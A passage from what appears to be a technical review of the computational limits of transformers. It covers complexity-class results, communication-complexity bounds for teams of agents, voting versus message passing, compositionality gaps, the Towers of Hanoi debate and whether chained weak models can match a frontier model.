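| Width or padding, polynomially | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Chain of thought, up to about log n tokens | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Looping, about log n times, with polynomial padding | TC¹, which includes connectivity |
| Looping, polylogarithmically many times, with polynomial padding | NC |
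| Chain of thought, polynomially | P |

Xu and Sato show that a chain of thought can carry out a computation in a number of tokens proportional to the number of operations, while looping takes a number of repetitions proportional to the computation's depth. For a computation with a million operations and a depth of 20, that means on the order of a million tokens with chain of thought and 20 repetitions with looping. However, looping needs enough working space for all the operations that must run at the same time.

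In principle, then, for any polynomial-time task, some small transformer can do it if a program calls it enough times in series and feeds back each token. This is the strongest theoretical result in favour of replacing a frontier model with weaker ones, but it shows only that suitable weights exist. The proof constructs them by hand for each task. A weak model trained on ordinary text won't have those weights, and the theorem doesn't show that further training would find them. One set of weights could serve for every task if it simulated a general-purpose computer, but somebody would still have to write the program for each task.

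A polynomial number of calls can also be impractically large. For each token, DeepSeek's V4 does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of the 49 billion parameters it uses. A small transformer that imitated V4 at one operation per token, generating 1,000 tokens per second, would take about three years to produce a single token of V4's output. It would also need V4's 1.6 trillion parameters as part of its input, because it is too small to store them.

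### Composition without unproved assumptions

Some limits on transformers don't depend on any conjecture. They concern composition, which means looking something up and then using the answer to look up something else. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) begins with a single-layer transformer. Its prompt lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and ends with a question such as "what is the profession of John's mother?"

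The proof replaces the model with three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier is asked for the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier one message, but can't talk to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that he will need Helen's profession, so her message has to give everyone's profession. With n people and n possible professions, that takes n log₂ n bits.

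An attention layer can't send that much. Each of its attention heads computes its own weighted average, so all of Faye's facts reach the question as one vector and one total weight per head. With H heads, vectors of d numbers per head and p bits per number, this comes to H(d + 1)p bits. A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can carry about 66,000 bits, so it must fail on some questions once the list has more than about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people and randomly chosen facts, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 17%.

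A transformer with two layers can answer the question, since the first can find Helen and the second can look up her profession. A single layer can also answer it by first writing "Helen" in a chain of thought. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, L. Their task has L lookups in a row, each of which needs the previous answer and another piece of the question. To solve it with L layers and no chain of thought, a transformer's width (heads times vector length times bits per number) has to grow as a power of n. With L + 1 layers, a width that grows only polylogarithmically in n is enough. The same is true for a single layer that writes L tokens of chain of thought.

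The proof relies on each position in a language model using information only from earlier positions. The prompt starts with the longest table and ends with the question, so the model processes the tables without any information about the question. If every position could use information from all the others, about log L layers would be enough. Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, credit Chen and colleagues with the first unconditional limits for decoder-only transformers, the type behind nearly all current language models. They use the same bound to find a function that is easy for shallow quantum circuits and hard for transformers of small width.

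The theorem gives no useful bound at realistic sizes, because it rules out only widths up to n^(1/2^(4L)). For two layers that is n^(1/256), which doesn't reach 2 until the prompt has 2^256 tokens, or about 10^77. The theorem does show that one more serial step can replace an exponential increase in width, and this result doesn't depend on the conjectures about TC⁰.

The theorem applies to fewer teams than the argument about rounds does. As with simpler networks, an ensemble is equivalent to one wider transformer of the same depth, so the bound applies to the members' total width. It therefore rules out small ensembles on very long prompts, but not ensembles with polynomially many members. A chain of L one-layer models, each doing one lookup, can solve the task easily.

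Peng and colleagues suggest that the conjectured limits explain much of why language models of the time failed at multi-step tasks such as long multiplication and logic puzzles. This is doubtful for multiplication, which is in TC⁰. The multiplication failures probably had more to do with training or with the number of layers in the particular models.

### One long chain or many short ones

One of the simplest ways to use a team of models is to sample many short chains of thought and take a vote. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared this with a single long chain on a version of connectivity in which a starting point connects to exactly one of two targets. A polynomially long chain can always find the right target. If connectivity is outside TC⁰, a vote among polynomially many chains of fixed length barely beats guessing on some inputs.

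The analysis of chains of intermediate length models a chain of thought as an explorer who starts at the given point and, at each step, looks up the neighbours of a point already found. The map consists of two separate copies of a row of intersections, with the targets at their far ends. Two paths connect each intersection to the next, one twice as long as the other, and the explorer can't tell which is shorter.

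If there are d stages and each short path has l links, the shortest route has l × d links. An explorer with slightly more than 2ld lookups almost always succeeds when d is large. With slightly fewer than 1.5ld, the explorer's advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as d grows, and a vote needs exponentially many explorers to compensate. Shortening the chains by little more than a quarter can therefore require exponentially many of them. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that transformers are limited to exploring this way. The result also applies only to independent chains. A team in which each call continues from the previous call's notes could succeed, because it is effectively one long chain.

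They then trained four-layer transformers on maps that also had dead ends. Some models learned from shortest routes, and others from complete records of a search that followed each path until it got stuck and then backtracked. All were trained on the same number of tokens. On maps with five stages, the models trained on full searches found a valid route every time, while those trained on shortest routes never did when they output the most likely next token at each step.

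The shortest-route models were guessing at each intersection. Their success rate closely matched the odds of guessing correctly every time, which are 1 in 768 for five stages and fall by a factor of four with each further stage. With five stages, it takes around 530 attempts to have an even chance of finding a valid route, and there must also be a way to recognise it. For the models trained on full searches, one longer chain always did better than several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens.

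Models could learn to write longer chains without new examples. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model trained on direct routes that weren't always the shortest, let it attempt many three-stage maps, and trained it further on the attempts a program had verified. Over four rounds of this, its rate of valid routes rose from 21% to 92%. Its chains also grew longer and included backtracking, which the original examples lacked.

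Three open language models with 32 billion parameters each followed a similar pattern on a two-stage map. They did no better than chance without a chain of thought, and their accuracy began to rise only after roughly 1,000 tokens, partly because they spent many tokens describing their plan. Voting helped little until the chains were long enough for a single answer to beat chance, after which it raised accuracy further. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the best way to divide computing power between longer chains and more chains may depend on the problem.

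## Theorems on models that each hold part of the input

Most of the results on parallel and serial calls assume that every model in a team has access to the whole input. If each model receives only part of the input, the models have to exchange information about their parts, and communication complexity measures how much they have to exchange.

Andrew Yao introduced the subject in 1979. In its basic version, Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits and have unlimited computing power. Theorists count only the bits they exchange in the worst case. Bob can always send Alice his entire string, so n bits are enough for her to work out the answer, and theorists study when fewer are enough.

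The number of bits Alice and Bob must exchange depends on the task. Alice can work out whether the two strings together contain an even or an odd number of 1s if Bob sends one bit telling her whether his own count is even or odd. But they need at least n bits to find out with certainty whether their strings are identical. Suppose they used fewer. There are 2^n strings that both of them might hold but fewer than 2^n possible exchanges, so there must be two different strings, x and y, such that the same exchange occurs when both hold x as when both hold y. That exchange would also occur if Alice held x and Bob held y, and they would wrongly conclude that their strings matched.

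For strings of a million bits, this comes to about 67,000 tokens at 15 bits per token. Alice and Bob can exchange far fewer tokens if they accept a tiny risk of error and share a source of random numbers. For each check, they pick a random set of positions and compare whether their strings have an even or odd number of 1s there. If the strings differ, each check detects the difference half the time, so 20 checks miss it less than once in a million cases.

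Randomness doesn't always help. Suppose the strings are calendars with n slots, and Alice and Bob want to know whether they share a free slot. The number of bits they must exchange is proportional to n, even if they accept occasional errors. The theory puts no limit on Alice's and Bob's computing power, so this holds for two frontier models as much as for two weak ones.

### Counting steps and messages

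Rizvi-Martel and colleagues adapted these ideas to teams of transformers. They split an input of N tokens equally among w agents, so each holds N/w tokens. At each time step, an agent can write one token of its own chain of thought, receive one token, or send one token to another agent or to all of them. One agent, the manager, gives the final answer.

Size and depth are defined much as they are for circuits, but with agents' steps in place of gates. Depth roughly determines the waiting time. Communication is the number of messages, with a broadcast to everyone counting as one. These measures leave out the work of reading the input, and they count a step the same whether its context is long or short.

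Unlike Alice and Bob, the agents have limited computing power. Each is a transformer with a fixed number of layers and hard attention, which means that each attention head takes information from exactly one position instead of mixing it from several. This simplification makes the agents weaker than the transformers in the TC⁰ results, which can count over a long input in a single pass. However, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that their lower bounds also apply to transformers with ordinary attention if the width and the number of bits per number stay fixed as inputs grow.

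### One agent can replay a whole team

A team can't do a task in substantially fewer total steps than a single agent. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call this conservation of size, and they prove it by having one agent simulate every team member in turn. The agent writes a member's name, then the token that member would have written, then the next member's name, and so on. After each name, it attends only to the tokens the named member would have seen. The single agent writes about two tokens for every step the team takes.

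A team can still save time because its members work in parallel. A team of w agents can be at most about w times faster than a single agent, since it can take at most w steps at once. To save time, it also has to communicate more. If the number of messages stays below a fixed limit, regardless of the input's length or the number of agents sharing it, a single agent can already do the task in a fixed number of steps.

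The replay works only if one agent has room for the whole input and a record of everything the team writes, and if every member of the team is a copy of the same network. The theorem therefore compares a single agent with a team whose members have less context but just as much skill. It doesn't show that a smaller or less well-trained model could take over any of the parts, or that one agent could replay a team of specialists unless that agent had all of their skills.

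*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from information theory. A team computes its messages from the full context, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. A single model with the full context could produce the same messages and then decide as the team would. The best possible single model is therefore at least as accurate as the team. Real models often fall short of this ideal when the context is long, so a team whose members each read less could be more accurate.

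### Looking up a fact

How much a team gains depends on the task, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues work out three cases. The easiest is recall, finding the value that goes with a given key. In their example, three agents hold two pairs each and must find the letter that goes with 7. Each agent searches its own pairs. Only the third has 7:D, so it sends D to the manager.

The number of serial steps and the number of messages stay constant regardless of the list's length or the number of agents. A single transformer can also find the value in a constant number of steps, so the team is no faster. The team's advantage is that no agent has to hold the whole list.

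### Tracking a state

State tracking means working out the final state after a series of changes, such as the position on a chessboard after a list of moves. The simplest example is computing the parity of a string of bits, which is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd.

Suppose four agents hold the pieces 11, 10, 01 and 00 of the string 11100100. The parities of these pieces are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The first agent sends its 0 to the second, which combines it with its own 1 to get 1. At the same time, the third sends its 1 to the fourth, which combines it with its own 0 and also gets 1. The second agent then sends its result to the fourth, which combines 1 and 1 to get 0. This is correct because the string has four 1s, an even number. The team needed three messages in two rounds.

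When N bits are split among w agents, each agent takes about N/w steps to process its own piece, and merging the results takes about log₂ w rounds. Depth therefore grows as N/w + log w, with about w messages and a total size of about N. For a million bits and 1,000 agents, this is roughly 1,000 steps followed by ten rounds of merging, compared with about a million steps for a single agent. The same method works for any state with a fixed number of possible values, because an agent can summarise the combined effect of its own changes without being given the state that preceded them.

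This is close to the best possible. Every agent's piece affects the answer, so every agent except the manager has to send something. The limit on depth follows from conservation of size and a theorem about single models. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any chain of thought for parity must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string.

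The proof sets some input bits to values that draw the attention heads away from the other bits. Each internal vector then depends on only a fixed number of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, setting a few more bits determines every token in the chain, and therefore the answer, while leaving many bits free. This is impossible for parity, because changing any free bit changes the answer.

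The proof needs hard attention. Parity is in TC⁰, and theorists have built transformers with other kinds of attention that compute it without a chain of thought. Training rarely finds such solutions for long strings, though, because small changes to the weights ruin the result. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, the models succeeded if their chains recorded the running parity at least about every third bit. Filling the chain with dots instead helped much less, even with more dots than input bits.

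### Following a trail of facts

The last case, k-hop reasoning, is composition with k lookups in a row. Suppose the question is "who is the friend of the boss of b?" One agent holds the fact that the boss of b is a, another that the friend of a is c, and a third, the manager, handles the question. The manager first queries the other agents for the boss of b, and the first agent returns "a". The manager then queries them for the friend of a, and the second agent returns "c".

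Like Faye in the proof about John's mother, the agent that knows a's friend can't tell that its fact matters until it hears about a. A question with k links therefore takes about k serial steps and k messages with this method, however many agents share the facts. Adding agents lets the team hold more facts, but it also increases the total computation, because all w agents search their facts at every step, for a size of about w × k.

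For the lower bound, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use a classic result from communication complexity. If one agent holds the odd-numbered steps in a series of k shuffles of five objects and another holds the even-numbered ones, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to k to find the combined effect. One token carries only about log(N + k) bits, so the worst-case depth is at least about k / log(N + k). In this worst case, the relevant facts are split between two agents. Other divisions can be much easier, and an agent that holds all the relevant facts can find the answer without communicating.

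| Task | Total steps (size) | Steps in series (depth) | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | About w | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking | About N | About N/w + log w | About w |
| k-hop reasoning | About w × k | About k | About k |

All three methods depend on knowing in advance how to divide the work. A person chose to merge parities in pairs, and the k-hop question lists its links in order. The theorems show that a good method exists for these tasks, but not how to find one for a task whose structure nobody understands.

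### Voting compared with passing messages

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compare message passing on parity with an ensemble that votes, where each voter has a chain of thought of about log N tokens. With a similar depth, N agents that pass messages always get the right answer. An ensemble needs at least 2^(N^c) voters to always get it right, where c is above zero and depends on the number of layers and heads in each model. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of N and holds even if every voter is a different model.

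The proof turns each voter into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers, d, and adds one majority gate to count the votes. James Aspnes and colleagues showed in 1991 that such a circuit must be enormous to compute parity. Unlike the voting result of Mirtaheri and colleagues, the proof doesn't depend on any conjecture about TC⁰. It assumes hard attention, because a single voter that could count over the whole string could compute parity alone.

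The bound is also too weak to give a useful minimum number of voters at realistic string lengths. In the proof, c is 1/(4d), so if d is ten and the string has a million bits, N^c is only about 1.4.

It also applies only to votes that are never wrong. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for votes with good but imperfect accuracy, but they haven't proved it. People usually use voting to reduce random errors. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) analyses a simple model in which each voter is right more than half the time. If the voters' errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. If the errors are correlated, that chance can level off, because extra votes don't help on questions that most voters get wrong. In the paper's comparison at equal budgets, several parallel attempts did better than one longer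 attempt at error correlations of 0 and 0.2, and worse at 0.5 and 0.8.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested voting on a task that required many steps in sequence. It used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and sampled enough short answers to match the number of tokens in a chain of thought. Voting was only slightly more accurate than a single short answer. It did worse than a larger model that answered directly, and much worse than the same model with a chain of thought.

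### Tests with Llama models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tried their methods on two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model with instructions and used a program to divide the input and deliver the messages, so the models didn't have to work out how to split the task. For comparison, eight copies of the same model each read the whole input and voted. Using 16 voters brought no significant improvement.

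The most detailed results come from a search task with the 8B model. The model had to find a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, hidden among essays by Paul Graham. The texts ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 words, and the sentence appeared at eleven different positions, with ten runs for each combination. Across all runs, the vote found the sentence 94% of the time, while a team in which each worker read 2,000 words found it 99.6% of the time.

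At 100,000 words, the vote scored 73% and the divided team scored 100%, although the voters read eight times as much text in total. The vote failed mostly at three of the eleven positions, where it found the sentence in at most one run out of ten. The voters evidently made the same mistakes, so adding more of them would probably not have helped. The chunk size and the number of voters were tuned on some of the same test cases, which may have inflated the scores of both methods. In theory, a single transformer can do this task easily, so the divided team's advantage must come from how the real model handles long texts.

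On parity, the 70B model was most accurate when it merged results in a tree, four at a time, and the tree's lead over the other methods grew with string length. A simpler team gave each worker eight bits and had one manager combine all the reports, which meant 64 reports for a 512-bit string. This team's accuracy fell less on long strings than the vote's did, but it was lower than the tree's. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues point out that using a single manager just moves the long-context problem to the manager.

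The 8B model did worse on parity with the same instructions, because it more often ignored the prescribed steps or copied a bit incorrectly. Small differences in reliability matter a great deal here. If each call is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, a tree that merges k results at a time gives the wrong answer with probability

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^M) / 2, where M = (N − 1)/(k − 1) is the number of calls.

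For 256 bits merged four at a time, M is 85. An error rate of 0.1% per call makes the final answer wrong about 8% of the time, and a rate of 1% makes it wrong 41% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For about a million bits, keeping the final error rate to 1% would allow only about one mistake in 35 million calls. Final error rates would be higher on a task where two mistakes didn't cancel out, as they do in parity.

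A harder test of state tracking used five balls that swap places between five bins. The tree method again did best with the 8B model, though accuracy fell as the number of swaps grew. But the prompts required each worker to start from the positions the previous worker had left. In effect, the workers formed a chain, so this test doesn't show that dividing the swaps can save time.

For k-hop reasoning, the models answered questions with 4 to 20 links, using 100, 200 or 500 facts about people's bosses, teachers and so on. Passing messages generally worked better than voting, and its advantage grew with the number of links. With four links, the vote was sometimes more accurate, perhaps because each round of messages added another chance of error. Passing messages also took many more calls on long questions. Each worker held 20 facts, so a 20-link question about 500 facts involved 25 workers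 and about 500 worker calls, compared with eight calls for the vote.

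## Tests of whether one model can combine steps it can do singly

In a chain, one call does A and the next does B to the result. A single model that answers immediately has to do both in one forward pass, and the theorems on composition show that this can be hard even when each step is easy. Researchers test for this problem by asking a model to do A alone, B alone, and then B on the result of A. A model that fails only the last test can do each step but can't combine them, and a program may be able to combine them instead.

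### The compositionality gap

Answering "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?" takes two lookups, or hops, from Hamlet to Denmark and then from Denmark to Copenhagen. Small models often get each hop right on its own but answer "Denmark" to the full question, according to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026).

Press and colleagues documented this kind of failure in OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2022 and called it the compositionality gap. The gap is the share of full questions a model gets wrong, among those for which it gets every hop right. If a model gets both hops right for 100 questions but answers only 60 of the full questions correctly, its gap is 40%.

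Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models. Their tasks included going from a book to its author's birth year and from an English word to the Spanish for its opposite. On four such tasks, the gap fell from 72% for Meta's Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion. Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and an instruction-tuned version of the largest model did no better than the one with 70 billion parameters.

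Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, had smaller gaps. With up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that answers directly. DeepSeek's R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for V3.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for the middle answer inside a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, by checking which words its internal vectors most resembled at each layer. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director, even where the year was correct. The model seems to have learned some two-hop answers as single associations. A chain of calls would therefore not always copy the single model's process. It could fail on a question that the single model answers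 directly if, for example, the weaker model doesn't know the director's name.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of longer compositions, tested models on multiplying numbers with up to five digits, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two that are next to each other. For each problem, Dziri and colleagues drew a graph of the intermediate results and how each depended on earlier ones, so they could see which step went wrong.

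Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. On three-digit by three-digit multiplication, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. After further training on about 1.8 million multiplication examples, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training on fully worked solutions gave the same result.

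Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models mostly match fragments of a calculation to fragments they have already seen, without learning a general method. As evidence, they showed that the partial calculations behind a correct answer appeared much more often in the training data than those behind a wrong one. They also found that on four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the intermediate steps.

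The match with training data is only a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier. But a more recent experiment with invented people points the same way. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models correctly answered up to 97% of single-hop questions about a held-out group. They still generally failed on questions such as the birthday of someone's friend, even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

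Dziri and colleagues also argued that long compositions must eventually fail. If each step has a fixed chance of error and the model rarely recovers from a mistake, the chance of a correct final answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Unless something catches and corrects the errors, this reasoning applies equally to a team of imperfect models.

The 2023 results are a poor guide to later models, which can do much longer exact calculations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that by 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 could look up 2,176 numbers in a list and add them with at least 80% accuracy. This task differs from multiplication, but it takes far more steps than multiplying two three-digit numbers. The collapse in accuracy at a few digits was therefore probably a weakness of the 2023 models and their training.

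### Towers of Hanoi and the dispute over it

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) found a similar collapse in reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used four puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

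The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to zero on the hardest. On the Towers of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which their accuracy reached zero, reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

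Shojaee and colleagues then put a step-by-step method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They took this as a sign that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding a plan.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, made three main objections:

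- **Output limits.** A full list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows only 12 or 13 disks. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- **Unsolvable puzzles.** In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, but the test counted these cases as failures.
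- **Code.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models got it right in nearly every attempt, though he ran only a few trials.

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases and the largest Hanoi puzzles but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They rejected code as a test because programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, and because they wanted to measure reasoning, not just correct answers.

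The evidence is against Lawsen's claim that output limits explain the failures. By Lawsen's own estimate, the solution to the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit. The models also typically made an illegal or wrong move around move 40 of 255, rather than stopping early. Lawsen's point about code matters more for splitting a capability, because a team can include ordinary programs. A model that can write a program to solve the fifteen-disk puzzle doesn't need to produce all 32,767 moves itself without an error.

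In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested output limits more directly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves per call and started each call where the last one had ended. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi still dropped sharply at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. They often made only legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

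On River Crossing, the same model solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is thus a poor measure of difficulty, since a short puzzle that requires search can be harder than a long one in which almost any sensible next move is right.

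### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Failures on the Towers of Hanoi could come from a bad plan or from mistakes in carrying out a good one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* separates the two by giving the model the plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. It doesn't have to plan or remember any facts from training.

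Nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time. Without a chain of thought, however, even the best model in this test, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones were usually just as good at the first step. Models were also much more accurate when they only had to do lookup or addition than when they had to do both.

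Small differences in accuracy per step become large differences in success over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes H steps without error with probability p^H. A model that is right 99% of the time has about an even chance of making at least one mistake in 69 steps. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance in about 693 steps.

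In practice, the error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect after 100 turns if the history was correct, but mistakes in it still made them less accurate. The mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer. For models that didn't write one, removing the earlier turns from the prompt improved accuracy. A program that starts a fresh call for each step and passes on only the current total can therefore be more accurate than a single long conversation with the same model.

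A second test gave all the words at once and measured how many a model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, could handle no more than six. With a chain of thought, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Grok 4 handled 384 and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432, all far fewer than GPT-5. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would make about one error every 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one every 540, so a single-step test would hardly distinguish them.

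The researchers think this explains much of the Apple result, since the models there also followed a correct plan at first and went wrong later. This explanation fits the Towers of Hanoi better than River Crossing, where models failed within a few moves.

### Several hops without written steps

To measure which steps a model can combine without a chain of thought, researchers require it to answer immediately. They also have to rule out lucky guesses and memorised answers.

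Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built such a test from well-known facts that rarely appear together. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The best results for three of the models were:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
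| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four hops. The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as padding, which gives the model extra working space. Without this padding, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Greenblatt couldn't fully turn off Gemini's reasoning and marked any response with visible reasoning as incorrect. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's score at a little under 10%.

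The difficulty was combining the facts. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 on this test, got 99.7% of the single hops right. When it could write out its reasoning, it got 96.8% of the full questions right, including those with four hops. Models also did better at recalling several facts and adding them up than at questions where each fact depended on the one before.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. Four of the questions end in the same way. They ask for the element whose atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of the inventor after whom a city's airport is named. They differ in how they identify the city:

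| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. The comparison is informal, and these questions are among those Subramani found especially instructive. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24, though both failed completely at decoding a message from a single worked example.

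### Whether the ability grows with scale

Larger models usually combine facts better, but Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) found that the improvement depended heavily on the type of middle answer. The best models they tested could combine two known facts about 80% of the time when the middle answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

How a model learned the facts also affects whether it can combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models learned invented facts through further training and could recall each one perfectly, but they did no better than chance when they had to combine two of them without a chain of thought.

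*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested the ability to combine steps in models of increasing size. The models had to give a person's birth year, which required first finding someone else born in the same year. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens of text, began to do better than guessing, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Changing the network's design didn't make the ability reliable either.

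In a smaller experiment, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, but the training data needed grew exponentially. Starting with easier questions reduced the data needed but didn't remove the problem. A program that chains model calls needs only one more call per hop, so for long chains of simple lookups it may take far fewer resources than training one model to do everything at once.

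The rise from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro and Astra is harder to attribute to size, because these models also differ in design and training. Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from looping, which would give it several chances to retrieve facts from the same layers. Raschka, a machine-learning writer, says that the press report about Astra's looping may be based on a misunderstanding of the design, and that a larger model would also do more computation before each token.

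### What a program can recover by chaining calls

When a model can answer every hop separately, a program that inserts each answer into the next question can recover nearly all of the missing capability. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, answered all 20 first hops and all 20 second hops in a set of two-hop questions, but only 12 of the full questions. Such a program should get all 20 right. On Greenblatt's questions, 99.7% accuracy on single hops would give about 98.8% over four hops if errors were independent, while one model that answers immediately scores roughly at chance.

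The frontier model can also write down its steps, so the fair comparison is often with its performance using a chain of thought. Chaining has a much smaller advantage in that comparison, and Opus 4.5 already scores 96.8%, so chaining can add little. Chaining also requires someone to divide the question into steps, which is easy in most of these tests only because the wording already lists them.

Chaining does not remove errors within the steps. Suppose a program split the 2,176-word addition task into 120-word pieces for Gemini 2.5 Pro and passed the total from each call to the next. If each piece succeeded 80% of the time, the whole chain would succeed about 2% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5 in a single call. Shorter pieces would help only if they lowered the error rate per step or if something checked the results. One later system solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of more than a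 million moves by taking a vote among several calls on every move.

Voting and chaining both need a model that can usually do the individual step. If a weak model has never learned who Belgrade's airport is named after, asking that question separately won't help, and every later call will build on a wrong answer. A chain in which four steps are 99% reliable and a fifth is 20% reliable succeeds about 19% of the time. Raising that figure requires a stronger model for the fifth step, a source for looking up the answer, or a way to divide that step further.

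## A million-step task cut into single steps

Every call in a chain adds its own chance of error, so even occasional mistakes make a million-step task hard to complete. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used their MAKER system to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Every call went to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Far stronger models start to fail at around eight disks when they write out the whole solution themselves.

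### One call per move

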